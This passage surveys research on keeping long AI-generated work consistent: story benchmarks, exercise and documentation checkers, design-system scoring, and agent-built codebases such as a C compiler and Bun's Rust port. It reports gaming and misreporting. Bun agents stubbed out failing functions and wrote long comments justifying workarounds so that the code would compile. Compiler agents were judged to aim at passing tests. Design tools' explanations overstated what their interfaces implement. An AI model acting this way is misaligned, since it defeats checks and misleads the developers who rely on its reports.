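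ConStory-Bench measures whether the parts of a story contradict each other, not whether the story follows the prompt. If a model writes 1,241 words when asked for at least 8,000, the benchmark doesn't count this as a consistency error.

### Where the errors occur

The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to a story's length, more slowly than the number of pairs of statements that could conflict, which grows with the square of the length.

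Most errors were about facts or timelines. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the error density was 0.224 for facts and details and 0.128 for timeline and plot, compared with 0.043 for world-building, the next largest category. Models need to remember specific details to avoid such errors, and the conflicting passages can be far apart. Passages that contradicted each other about geography were separated by 31% of the story on average, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. For unexplained changes in point of view, the gap was only 5%.

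Li and colleagues also report that contradictions cluster around the middle of a story. Their evidence is mostly the average position of each error type, which is between 34% and 49% of the way through the story for six of the seven types. Evenly spread errors would average 50%, so these averages don't establish a cluster.

The last pattern concerns *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

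H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and 1 when two tokens are equally likely. In stories by two small Qwen3 models, average entropy was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole. Li and colleagues suggest that a writing system could run a check whenever entropy rises. But names, dates and numbers are hard to predict even when they are correct, and many errors involve them. A better test would compare wrong details with correct details of the same kind.

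### Newer models and divided work

The models in ConStory-Bench date from 2025 or earlier, and it isn't clear that newer ones contradict themselves less. *MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on 38 of the benchmark's prompts, but used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge instead of o4-mini, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

They also tested systems that divide the writing into stages. In their own system, MUSE, one stage plans the story and a fresh session then writes each scene. The session receives the plan, notes on the characters, the key facts and the end of the previous scene. Reviewers then check the scenes for continuity and other problems. The table gives errors per 10,000 words:

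| Model | Whole story from one prompt | MUSE | Four earlier multi-stage systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.520 | 1.247 | 10.52–13.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 3.18–7.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.193 | 1.650 | 2.72–6.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.067 | 2.117 | 0.84–7.15 |

Every multi-stage system produced more contradictions than the same model writing alone. Coding agents are in a similar situation, since they also have to continue work they don't remember. The exact ratios are uncertain because a density of 0.067 corresponds to only two or three errors in 38 stories of about 9,000 words each. MUSE's stories also scored higher than single-prompt stories on a test of writing quality, and a more eventful plot may contain more facts to contradict.

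Dividing the work doesn't always increase errors. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also has models write one scene at a time, but it keeps a record of events, relationships and each character's current state. It compares every new scene with the record and repairs sentences that conflict with it. Li, Yang and colleagues tested three models at minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. In the eight combinations of model and length where the model made any errors without the system, the system cut the density of errors by 51% to 87%.

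Each combination had only 20 stories, and the system checks for much the same kinds of error the benchmark counts. The record does seem to reduce errors, because removing it raised the error density from 0.13 to 0.75 in a test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The experiment also confirmed that longer stories don't necessarily have a higher density of errors. Without the system, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's density fell from 1.07 at the shortest length to 0.66 at the longest, while Qwen3.5-Plus's rose from 0.17 to 0.33. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also had a higher density than the older DeepSeek-V3.2 at all three lengths.

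A record may help less when the model can already see the whole story. In *When Stories Evolve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models continue interactive stories for up to 20 steps, always with the full history available. Adding a structured record of the story's world did not reliably improve consistency. Letting separate agents decide what the characters do made six leading models' stories richer but lowered their consistency by about 3 points out of 100.

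The most consistent model, GPT-5.6-sol, scored 99.0, which means that about 99% of its stories were still free of contradictions, averaged over the 20 steps. Among the six leading models, 56% of the contradictions first appeared after step 10, so a 10-step test would have missed them.

### From one story to a set of documents

Extracting claims, pairing them and quoting the evidence also works for a set of documents, but it is harder to decide which claim is wrong. ConStory-Bench treats the earlier passage as true and the later one as the error, because a story establishes its facts as it goes along. Documents have no such order, so if a tutorial and a reference page disagree, either could be wrong, just as either the diagram or the code could be wrong in a reflexion model.

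### Course exercises with planted errors

A programming exercise is a set of documents that have to agree. The problem statement describes the task, the template gives students starting code, the solution shows one correct answer, and the tests grade submissions. Students usually see only the statement and the template, so if those conflict, they have to guess which one to follow.

Dietrich, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Multi-Artifact Consistency Verification for Programming Exercise Quality Assurance*, distinguish five categories of inconsistency:

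- Structural: two artifacts make claims about the same code that can't both be true, such as different types for a method's result.
- Semantic: artifacts use different names for the same thing. For example, the statement asks for calculateTotal() but the template contains getPrice().
- Assessment: the grading doesn't match what the exercise teaches.
- Temporal: the order of the material conflicts with what students need to know first.
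- Scope: artifacts imply different amounts or depths of work.

Their benchmark, PECV-bench, covers only the first two categories. They made 91 altered versions of three Java exercises, containing 93 planted errors in total, of which 23 were naming errors and 70 were structural. The alterations they describe are in the statement, the template or the solution, so the results give little information about conflicts with the tests.

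In three runs over all the versions, a checker running on o4-mini had 3 × 93 = 279 chances to find a planted error. It found 254 of them and raised 148 false alarms. *Recall* is the share of errors that a checker finds, and *precision* is the share of its reports that are correct:

recall = 254/279 ≈ 0.91

precision = 254/(254 + 148) ≈ 0.63

The *F1 score* combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.75

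With a recall of 0.91, an F1 of 0.75 means that more than a third of the checker's reports are false alarms. A checker with precision and recall swapped would have the same F1, but it would miss 37% of the errors and only 9% of its reports would be false.

In practice, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the reports, since every version in the benchmark contained an error and most real exercises may not. The checker raised 148 false alarms in 273 checks, or 0.54 per exercise. If it performed the same way on 100 exercises, only 10 of which contained an error, it would find about 9 of the errors and raise about 54 false alarms, so only one report in seven would be correct.

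False alarms are easier to reduce than missed errors. Artemis' *Consistency Check*, the documentation of a platform for such exercises, describes a later version of the checker that runs on GPT-5 mini and uses another model call to verify the reported problems. On the same 91 exercise versions, its precision was 0.89 and its recall 0.93. On a larger set of 325 versions in six languages, precision was 0.82 and recall only 0.77. Recall on the larger set was 0.79 without the verification step or any filtering of files, so the first pass had already missed most of the errors that the full system missed.

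### Documentation that looks right in its own file

The exercises are small enough for a model to read in full. In a larger project, an agent has to choose which files to open, and a false statement in one file can look reasonable until the agent reads another. Gawde, Repantis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-as-AI-Service*, studied this problem at Meta on a software development kit of about 200 source files (a package of code that other developers build on). They gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a search tool covering the code, tests, examples and documentation, and compared its work with that of the same agent using only ordinary tools for reading and searching files.

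The first case study was a review of the comments in a 900-line file. With ordinary tools, the agent added comments to five methods that had none, but found no problems in the existing comments. With the search tool, it added the same five and found problems in four existing comments. One implied that a method removes an object immediately, but another part of the system delays the removal until the next processing cycle. A developer who trusts that comment may assume the object is gone while it still exists. Another comment referred to a method by its old name.

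In the second case study, a series of model calls wrote a tutorial and checked it. The checks confirmed 17 claims about the code and approved the tutorial, but a review with the search tool found four more problems. One of them took several steps to trace:

1. The tutorial builds an object from a mesh, which is a custom 3D shape, and makes it interactive.
2. Users can touch an object directly only if it has a component that detects collisions.
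3. The kit adds this component automatically to simple built-in shapes, but not to meshes.
4. The tutorial doesn't add it either, so touching the object may do nothing. No error message appears, and selecting the object with a pointer still works.

Checking each claim in the tutorial can't reveal this problem, because it is in a step the tutorial leaves out. Someone has to work out what the example needs and then look for it in the code.

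The study gives good examples of such errors but can't show how common they are or how many the search tool finds. Gawde and colleagues kept only findings that they judged important and that the ordinary agent had missed, and they didn't count errors that both agents missed. Some of the benefit may also come from extra effort, because in the first case study the agent made about 18 model calls with the search tool and only two or three without it. It still finished 22% sooner with the tool.

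### What the checkers miss

A checker may find no contradictions because the documents are consistent or because it is bad at finding contradictions. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, tested for this difference using 449 documents with one planted contradiction each and 442 without any. They asked two older models directly whether each document contradicted itself. In a second method, called self-criticism, the model also reviewed its answer and could change it.

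| Model and method | Flagged, with a planted contradiction | Flagged, without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct question | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 67% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, direct question | 62% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, self-criticism | 27% | 12% |

Suppose one writer never contradicts itself and another does so in a fifth of its documents. Llama with self-criticism would flag 12% of the first writer's documents and

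0.2 × 0.27 + 0.8 × 0.12 ≈ 0.15, or 15%,

of the second writer's. The two would look almost equally consistent.

Flagging a document as contradictory is also easier than finding the contradiction. When GPT-4o correctly flagged a document after a direct question, it quoted the planted sentence 70% of the time. Overall, it identified the planted sentence in 54% of the documents that had one.

Tan and colleagues then joined documents in pairs, so each new document had two planted sentences. When asked directly, GPT-4o flagged 88% of these documents but never quoted both planted sentences. It returned about two sentences per document, which suggests that it usually stopped after finding one conflict. When the researchers removed the quoted sentences and asked again until the model found nothing more, it identified both planted sentences in 35% of the documents. But it also returned about eight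 sentences per flagged document, most of them unrelated to the planted errors.

ConStory-Bench's checker also misses many errors. Li and colleagues tested it on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, and it found 550. If it also finds 55% of natural errors, and all its reports are correct, GPT-5's true error density is about 0.21 instead of 0.113. The checker found 62.5% of planted factual errors but only 35% of planted narrative and style errors, so the latter may be more common than the benchmark suggests.

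The same test gives the checker a precision of 0.88, but this figure is hard to interpret. Of the checker's 622 reports, 72 didn't match a planted error and were counted as false alarms. The test stories came from a Qwen3 model that was also in the main benchmark. There, the checker reported 0.27 errors per story, and all of them were counted as real. At that rate, 200 stories would yield about 54 reports of unplanted errors. Many of the 72 reports could therefore be errors the model made itself, or many of the errors counted in the benchmark could be false alarms. The test can't show which, because its answer key lists only the planted errors.

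Human readers could judge the unplanted cases, but they miss errors too. Two professional novelists read the same 200 stories and found only 14% or 17% of the planted errors (the paper is inconsistent about which). They earned a dollar per story and finished in two days, so slower readers would probably do better. Chen and colleagues did compare their judges with human labels on stories without planted errors, and the judges' majority verdict was 85.7% accurate. Accuracy here means agreement with the human labels, so a contradiction that both the people and the models missed would count as a correct verdict.

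## GUIDE: judging whether generated screens belong to one product

A checker can show that two documents contradict each other by quoting both, but two screens of an application can clash without stating anything that conflicts. For example, one might have rounded buttons and plenty of space while the other has square buttons and a dense layout. Product teams try to prevent this with a *design system*, a shared collection of components (such as buttons, cards and menus), visual specifications (such as colors, type sizes and spacing) and rules for using them.

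Using only approved components doesn't guarantee that screens belong together. Suppose the clinic's design system has two approved buttons, one blue and one gray. On the calendar screen, the blue button confirms an appointment and the gray one cancels it. If an agent makes "Cancel" blue and "Pay" gray on the payments screen, a patient who is used to the calendar may cancel a payment by mistake. Requiring approved components can also rule out custom ones that a designer would have accepted, as Lee, Wang and colleagues point out in *GUIDE* (2026).

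Lee and colleagues studied applications in which a model generates screens while people are using them. Designers can't review these screens in advance, so they have to shape the generator instead. GUIDE lets designers do this inside Figma, a widely used design program.

### What the designer and the generator can observe

In Lee and colleagues' formulation, a generator G doesn't have one fixed answer to a prompt x. It draws a screen y from a distribution of possible screens:

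y ~ G(x)

The designer's judgment of how well a screen y conforms is written c(y). Many different screens can conform, and a screen can be polished and usable without conforming. The goal is to shift the distribution of generated screens toward higher c(y).

The designer can inspect only samples from the distribution. If 5% of a generator's screens don't conform, a designer who looks at eight has a 66% chance of seeing only conforming ones (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66). The generator has only the reference screens, the written guidelines, and the designer's choices and edits to work from. It has no access to c, which is partly a matter of taste that designers struggle to put into words.

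### Learning a score from existing apps

To train a model that estimates conformance, Lee and colleagues took 2,071 screenshots from 52 Android apps. As a substitute for the designer's judgment, they assumed that screens from the same app share one design. They used 40 apps for training, six for choosing the best version of the model and six for testing.

Each training example has a set of reference screens from one app and two candidates, one of which should conform better. There are three types of comparison:

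- **Different app.** Another screen from the same app should beat a screen from a different app.
- **Reconstruction.** A language model rebuilt a screen as web code. The original should beat the rebuilt version, which has the same content but probably small deviations in color, spacing or components.
- **Blend.** A model restyled a rebuilt screen to look like a second app, and the researchers applied 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the code changes. Versions with fewer changes should score higher against the first app's references and lower against the second's.

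The scorer uses an image encoder, g, to turn each screenshot into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its visual style as a direction in space. It averages the embeddings of the reference set R into a prototype, p, and compares the candidate x with that prototype:

s(x, R) = α · cos(g(x), p) − b

The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same and falls as the angle between them grows. The constants α and b, also learned in training, only rescale the result. For example, in two dimensions, if two references point at 0° and 20°, the prototype points at 10°. A candidate at 30° is 20° from the prototype, so its cosine is about 0.94. A candidate at 70° is 60° away, so its cosine is 0.5.

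Lee and colleagues compared the scorer on the six test apps with GPT-5.6 Luna, a proprietary model that used the references to pick the better of two candidates. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Comparison | Learned scorer | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Different app | 91.3% | 94.7% |
| Original or reconstruction | 82.4% | lower than the scorer |
| Blends of two designs | 72.7% | lower than the scorer |

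The proprietary model was better at telling apps apart, but the much smaller scorer was up to 11% better at the finer distinctions. Both generally improved with more references, and the largest gain came from increasing the number from one to three.

In another test, the researchers matched each test screenshot to the most similar of the other screens. The trained encoder picked one from the same app 96.7% of the time, compared with 91.8% before training and 77.0% when comparing colors alone.

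The reconstruction result is the hardest to interpret, because the original is always a real screenshot and the alternative always comes from a model. The scorer may have learned to detect rebuilt screens in general, not departures from a particular app's style. Scoring the same pairs against an unrelated app's references would help distinguish these explanations. If the scorer still rated the originals higher, it would be responding to something other than the app's style.

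Lee and colleagues found one such shortcut. System bars and navigation controls revealed which screenshots were real, so the researchers cropped the top and bottom tenth of every image. But cropping also removes part of the navigation, which should stay the same from screen to screen.

### Turning edits into rules

GUIDE's generator receives the reference screens and a file called design.md, which describes the product's colors, typography and components, much as a context file describes a codebase. A round of work has five steps:

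1. The designer describes a screen, and GUIDE generates eight candidates, two from each of four versions of design.md.
2. The designer picks one, edits it and marks it as complete.
3. GUIDE adds the finished screen to the references and keeps the version of design.md that produced the chosen candidate.
4. A language model compares the screen before and after the edits and writes four updated versions of design.md, which can interpret the edits differently.
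5. The scorer updates its prototype, either by averaging in the finished screen or by moving toward the chosen candidate and away from the rejected ones.

The fourth step has to infer a standing constraint from a single example. If a designer changes the color of the main button, the change probably applies to other screens too, but enlarging a box to fit a longer sentence probably doesn't. The model is prompted to record only edits that look like deliberate choices for the whole product, and to leave out any it can't classify.

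In a finished application, no designer is there to choose, so the system generates eight candidates and shows the user the one with the highest score.

### The study with practitioners

Twelve practitioners with 1.5 to 6 years of experience each used GUIDE on two mobile app designs. They started with two or three reference screens per app and created four more. They then compared ten pairs of newly generated screens per app. In each pair, one screen came from the system after their feedback and the other from the system before any feedback, when it already had the original references and a generated design.md. The practitioners did not know which was which.

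Participants preferred the tuned system's screens in 61.5% of the 239 comparisons that weren't ties, which is a modest benefit. Eight participants favored the tuned system overall, three were evenly split and one favored the untuned version. Counting participants is the safer test because one person's 20 choices aren't independent, and by that count the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

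The study also can't show which part of GUIDE helped. The tuned system had four more reference screens than the baseline, as well as a revised design.md and an updated scorer. For two of the ten test screens per app, the participant had just designed a screen of the same type, so the tuned system had a finished example to imitate.

The scorer was much less accurate here than on the test apps. It ranked the candidate that a participant chose above a rejected one 64.7% of the time, or 59.6% when Lee and colleagues tested the scorers from every round on the same screens. Some decline was likely, because all eight candidates came from the same generator and participants also considered content, usability and how much repair a candidate would need. But in a finished application the scorer would have to choose among eight similar candidates, so these figures indicate its usefulness better than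 the 91.3% does.

Two participants who started from the same learning app ended up with different products. One had a lighter theme and several columns of buttons, and the other had dark green headers. Lee and colleagues describe both as internally consistent, unlike the screens from the untuned system, but they can't both be close to what the app's original designer wanted. Participants had to guess the designer's intent from a couple of screens, so the study measures how well the generated screens match each participant's interpretation of that intent.

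### Grading with a rubric

A team can also write down what each grade means and have a person or a model judge apply it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AUV-BENCH*, worked with professional designers to write five-point scales for eight aspects of a web page. One of them is component consistency:

| Grade | Components with the same function or rank |
|---|---|
| 5 | follow clear, unified rules for size, structure and how they show their state |
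| 4 | are generally consistent, with occasional small deviations |
| 3 | follow a recognizable system with several noticeable breaks, such as equal-ranking buttons of different sizes |
| 2 | often have different designs and lack unified rules |
| 1 | differ so much that the page looks fragmented |

The scale applies to a single page and doesn't refer to any particular product, so a page in another company's style can score 5.

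*FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extended rubric grading to whole sets of screens. In each of its 84 tasks, an agent receives brand colors, fonts and basic components and must produce about nine screens of one product. Two of the 22 grading criteria concern consistency, including whether navigation and visual language stay the same across screens. The 11 models tested scored between 80% and 93% on these two criteria.

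Such grades are fairly noisy. In Deng and colleagues' study, designers' agreement on component consistency was 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 ranked pages in roughly the same order as the designers (a correlation of 0.62) but graded them almost a full point too high on average. The researchers could correct for this only because they had the designers' ratings.

Model judges also miss small faults. When Deng and colleagues planted visual defects in pages, two Qwen models gave 83.5% and 86.4% of the pages the same overall grade as before. A mild defect may not deserve a lower grade, but models also had trouble finding the defects. The best model, Claude Opus 5, picked out the damaged version, named the right types of defect and located every defect without false alarms in only 24.7% of cases.

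*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) compared learned scores with model judges at rating how similar two designs are. A model judge agreed best with human reviewers. But when the researchers altered a design in increasing steps, their trained embedding score changed steadily in one direction, while the judge's score didn't. Without that training, embeddings barely distinguished a restyled page from a restructured one.

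A learned score therefore seems better suited to ranking many similar candidates against one product, as GUIDE does. But it gives a number without a reason, so a designer can't tell what to fix. A rubric provides reasons, and more detailed criteria make its grades more reliable. Huang and colleagues found that model judges agreed with designers' preferences in 65.6% of comparisons when they gave one overall grade, and in 76.6% when they used all 22 criteria.

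### Screens that match out of habit

Screens can earn a high grade for consistency because the model designs everything in much the same way. In *FigmaEval*, Claude Opus 5.5 always inspected the supplied design system before building. Three other models did so in only 14% to 29% of runs, yet they scored 86% to 87% for consistency, compared with 93% for Opus. They may have looked at the design system later, but a model that repeats the same layout on every screen would also do well on the consistency criteria.

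Rusia and colleagues measured this habit. They wrote pairs of briefs that asked for the same type of page for two different kinds of business, and scored how much the resulting designs differed, from 0 (alike) to 1 (distinct):

| Comparison | Models | Human designers |
|---|---|---|
| Same page type, different business | 0.581 | 0.902 |
| Same brief, compared with other companies' models | 0.592 | 0.764 |

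Changing the business altered a model's design about as much as giving the same brief to another company's model. GPT-6 Astra's designs varied least across businesses, scoring 0.472. Designs for unrelated tasks averaged 0.811, so models can produce varied designs when the task changes.

The gap between models and people is probably smaller than it looks in the table. Several designers produced the human examples, so the difference between two human examples may reflect two designers rather than one designer's range. The designers also had access to public design libraries, which the models didn't. The researchers work for Kombai, a company that sells AI tools for interface design.

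Because of this habit, a clinic and a bank that use the same model could each get a consistent set of screens and still end up with similar products. Neither would notice this from its own screens alone.

The tools' explanations can make the problem harder to notice. Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026), in *Design Theater*, gave 24 design tasks to five tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Vercel v0. The tools produced 120 interfaces, along with explanations of their design choices. The study has three measures:

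- The *Thinking Fidelity Score* is the share of concrete design decisions in the explanation that the interface implements, with half credit for partial implementation. It averaged 0.75, and 0.66 on tasks about interactive behavior.
- The *Principle Adherence Score* is the share of usability principles implied by the prompt that the interface implements. It averaged 0.54. On the tasks about behavior, four of the five tools implemented at most one of 16 principles.
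- The *Design Homogeneity Index* is the distance between different tools' interfaces for the same prompt. Averages for pairs of tools ranged from 0.119 to 0.151 for visual appearance, from 0.181 to 0.211 for layout and from 20.6 to 39.7 for color, each on its own scale.

The first result doesn't by itself show that about a quarter of the stated decisions are missing from the interface, which is how Imteyaz and colleagues interpret it. A tool that fully implemented half of its decisions and partly implemented the other half would also score 0.75.

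They also argue that the explanations create "surface-level contextualization". An explanation mentions the client's audience and needs, so the interface seems tailored even when it consists of familiar defaults.

The homogeneity index is weak evidence that the interfaces converge on defaults. A narrow range of averages shows that the pairs of tools were about equally far apart, but not that they were close together. The study had no human designs for comparison, and it limited every tool to plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript, which may have reduced variety. Its measure of visual appearance also relies on UIClip, one of the embeddings that Rusia and colleagues found insensitive without further training. Their comparison with human designs is better evidence of convergence.

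GUIDE's scorer is less vulnerable to this confound than a general rubric, because it compares screens with one particular product. But if a client's style happens to resemble the model's defaults, generated screens will score well even if the generator ignored the references. As with designs that an agent can guess from convention in code, a control would help. Researchers could generate screens for the same prompts with and without the client's references and design.md, score both sets against the client's references R, and calculate:

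average score with the client's materials − average score without them

A difference near zero would mean that the materials did not measurably contribute to the match. Lee and colleagues' user study can't provide this figure because even the untuned system had the references and a design.md.

### What the scores leave out

GUIDE is trained as if every screen of an app shows what its designer wanted. Real apps also contain leftovers from earlier redesigns and screens built in a hurry, so the scorer learns to count these as conforming too. The test set has only six apps, so one unusual app could shift the results by several points. It also offers few chances to test the hardest case, telling apart similar-looking products in the same industry.

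The scorer uses only screenshots, not the exact color codes and margins that Figma stores. A screenshot can't show whether a button does the same thing on every screen, whether someone can operate the page from a keyboard, or whether a screen reader can announce its labels. In *Design Theater*, the tools did worst on interactive behavior, which screenshots don't capture.

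## Three large codebases: a compiler, a port and a change across 189 files

In GUIDE, a few finished screens served as the reference for new ones. Three software projects from 2026 needed a reference that could keep thousands of edits consistent. In the first, agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. In the second, agents translated a half-million-line program into a different language. In the third, an agent removed a basic assumption from a large application.

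### A compiler tested against another compiler

A compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) described how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000.

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote only a short description of the goal. The compiler had to work without outside libraries, be compatible with the established compiler GCC, support several types of processor and be able to compile the Linux kernel. Carlini specified a few aspects of the internal design but not how to build them. No agent directed the others. Each one repeated the same steps:

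1. It started a fresh session with its own copy of the shared code.
2. It claimed a task by adding a text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git forced the second to choose another.
3. It did the work, merged in the other agents' changes, uploaded the result and deleted the text file.

These claims stopped two agents from doing the same task, but not from doing related tasks in incompatible ways. Carlini relied on tests to prevent that, and put most of the effort into them because agents with a flawed test would "solve the wrong problem".

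While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the script recompiled some of the new compiler's files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files.

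If the new compiler mishandles one file out of 1,024, repeatedly halving the set of suspect files finds it in ten builds. But some pairs of files failed only when the new compiler compiled both, so checking each file alone would never have revealed the fault. Because halving can separate such a pair and make the failure disappear, Carlini needed a further search to find them.

The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It relied on GCC for one stage of booting Linux on x86 processors, and the programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off. Such projects have since become much cheaper. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes another C compiler in Rust, which cost $44.38 in model tokens. It passed all 220 cases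 in one test suite, but those cases are far smaller than the Linux kernel.

### Where the compiler's structure came from

Passing a test suite doesn't show that code is well organized. Carlini therefore told one agent to merge duplicate code, the source of most of the growth in verbosity in SlopCodeBench. Another agent criticized the design from the viewpoint of a Rust developer and restructured the code. Carlini judged the final code reasonable but "nowhere near the quality" that an expert might produce.

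Carlini reports that, near the end, new features and bug fixes frequently broke existing features as agents tried to fix the compiler's remaining limitations. He set up automatic checks to block such changes, but a check can reject a bad change without making the code easier to change correctly.

*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) was more favorable. Lattner, who created LLVM, a widely used foundation for compilers, called the result a "competent textbook implementation" (quoted by gu-log, 2026) and credited the project with "maintaining coherence across an entire engineering system" (in a passage skybrian posted to a discussion site). Lattner also thought the agents had aimed more to pass tests than to build general abstractions.

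The agents probably kept to one architecture because most C compilers have the same main parts, and the model had learned that arrangement in training. According to gu-log, the compiler's architecture is strikingly similar to LLVM's. As in Build-and-Find, convention filled in much of what the written description left out. A project with an unusual design wouldn't have this advantage.

It is hard to say how well the structure would survive years of changes. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, noted in July that the compiler had received no changes for months.

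### Bun: the old program as a reference

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner, its creator, wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Mistakes in releasing memory caused recurring crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, but Sumner estimated that translating Bun into Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year.

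Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how up to 64 Claude agents at a time translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner had joined Anthropic when it bought Bun in December 2025. The agents had several references:

- The old code showed what each of the 1,448 Zig files did and how.
- Bun's test suite has about 60,000 tests, which make over a million individual checks. Its authors wrote it in TypeScript, so it could test either version.
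- A porting guide specified how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and a second file recorded how long each piece of data had to remain in memory.

Sumner had decided to keep the old code's structure, so the old code could also serve as a reference for how to arrange the new code. The aim was a translation that looked almost mechanical, which the team could make more natural later. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes some rules from the 600-line guide. One banned Rust's built-in feature for asynchronous functions, so that the code would keep using callbacks and state machines, "same as the Zig". Another required agents to leave a note wherever Rust forced them to arrange the code differently.

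Sumner tested the rules before the main run, according to Anthropic's guide to such migrations (2026). One agent translated three files with the rules, and another translated the same kind of sample "like a senior Rust engineer". A third agent compared the results and wrote new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread throughout the project.

During the main run, two reviewing agents checked each translated file. When they kept finding the same mistake, the fix was to add a rule to the guide and regenerate the affected files. Anthropic says drift has "nowhere to hide" in this process because reviewers cite a rule for every finding, but that can only be true of drift that breaks a rule.

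The old structure didn't help with dividing the code into packages. Bun's Zig code compiled as a single unit, but Sumner wanted about 100 Rust packages so that the code would compile faster. Parts of the old code depended on one another in a circle, which Rust doesn't allow between packages. The agents first wrote down where those parts should go and then moved them. The move revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided among themselves.

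The agents sometimes satisfied the reference while defeating its purpose. When told to get every package to compile, they replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both behaviors stopped within a few hours.

### What the port got wrong

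Sumner merged the new version only after it passed the entire test suite on all six platforms. Even so, by July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, or features that had stopped working.

Most of the bugs came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig's assertion function always runs its contents. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from release builds, so the file was added to the list only in debug builds. A reviewer comparing the two versions line by line could easily have approved the translation.

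Another regression came from unfinished work. An agent had set a storage size to 64 and left a comment that a later phase would supply the right value, but none did. The old size was usually 2,048. The reduction cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why anyone should trust the test suite to catch mistakes in a million new lines when it had missed so many bugs in the old ones. All 19 regressions passed the tests, which supports his objection. But the port didn't rely on tests alone, since the agents could also consult the old code, and Rust's compiler ruled out some kinds of error that the tests had missed for years.

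Kelley also thought the old code was poor, with "hacks on top of hacks". A faithful translation keeps such flaws. For example, the agents copied a bug in the Zig code that could cause a write just past the end of a list. The mistaken storage size of 64 let Bun trigger this bug, and the Rust version then crashed instead of writing to the wrong place.

Some of the new code also lacks the protection that motivated the port. Rust lets programmers mark code as *unsafe*, which makes them responsible for following memory rules that the compiler can't check. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system produced a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code and roughly 4,000 would have to stay unsafe. In July, about 4% of the code was still in unsafe blocks.

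Sumner reports that the new code feels very similar to the old and that anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust one. This is good evidence that the port preserved the structure, but it comes from the person who led the project and doesn't show that the structure was good.

Later reports describe a working product with many pending changes. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside an installed copy. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release in August, with fixes for more than 2,900 issues. Just before that release, *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) counted over 5,000 open proposals for changes. In one month, Bun's bot had made 15,800 commits and Sumner had made 790.

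The backlog shows that agents propose changes faster than the project accepts them, but it reveals little about how well the code is organized. The team has at least kept adding large features. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced a built-in TypeScript type checker, which is also a port of an existing program and passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests.

### A specification for behavior that didn't exist yet

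The Bun team could compare every result with a program that already worked. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a change for which no such program existed. The software being changed was a commercial coding agent with 717,725 lines of TypeScript in 3,648 files. When a user closed the panel showing a model's response, the software stopped generating it. Abenhaïm wanted generation to continue, so that a user who reopened the panel would see the same response still arriving, with nothing missing or repeated.

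Much of the code assumed that the panel would stay open. The existing tests covered the old behavior, so they couldn't judge the new one. Abenhaïm also decided not to review the generated code. Instead, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol worked through five phases:

1. **Ideate.** It studied the request and the existing code, and Abenhaïm confirmed the scope.
2. **Specify.** It wrote a specification that covered changes to 110 files.
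3. **Refine.** In 14 separate sessions, it compared the specification with the existing code and corrected the specification. The number of files grew to 160 as it discovered more dependencies. The last session found nothing to correct, and Abenhaïm froze the specification.
4. **Code.** It implemented the specification in under two and a half hours, then fixed compiler and test errors in less than another hour.
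5. **Verify.** In 17 further sessions, it compared the code with the frozen specification and corrected the code.

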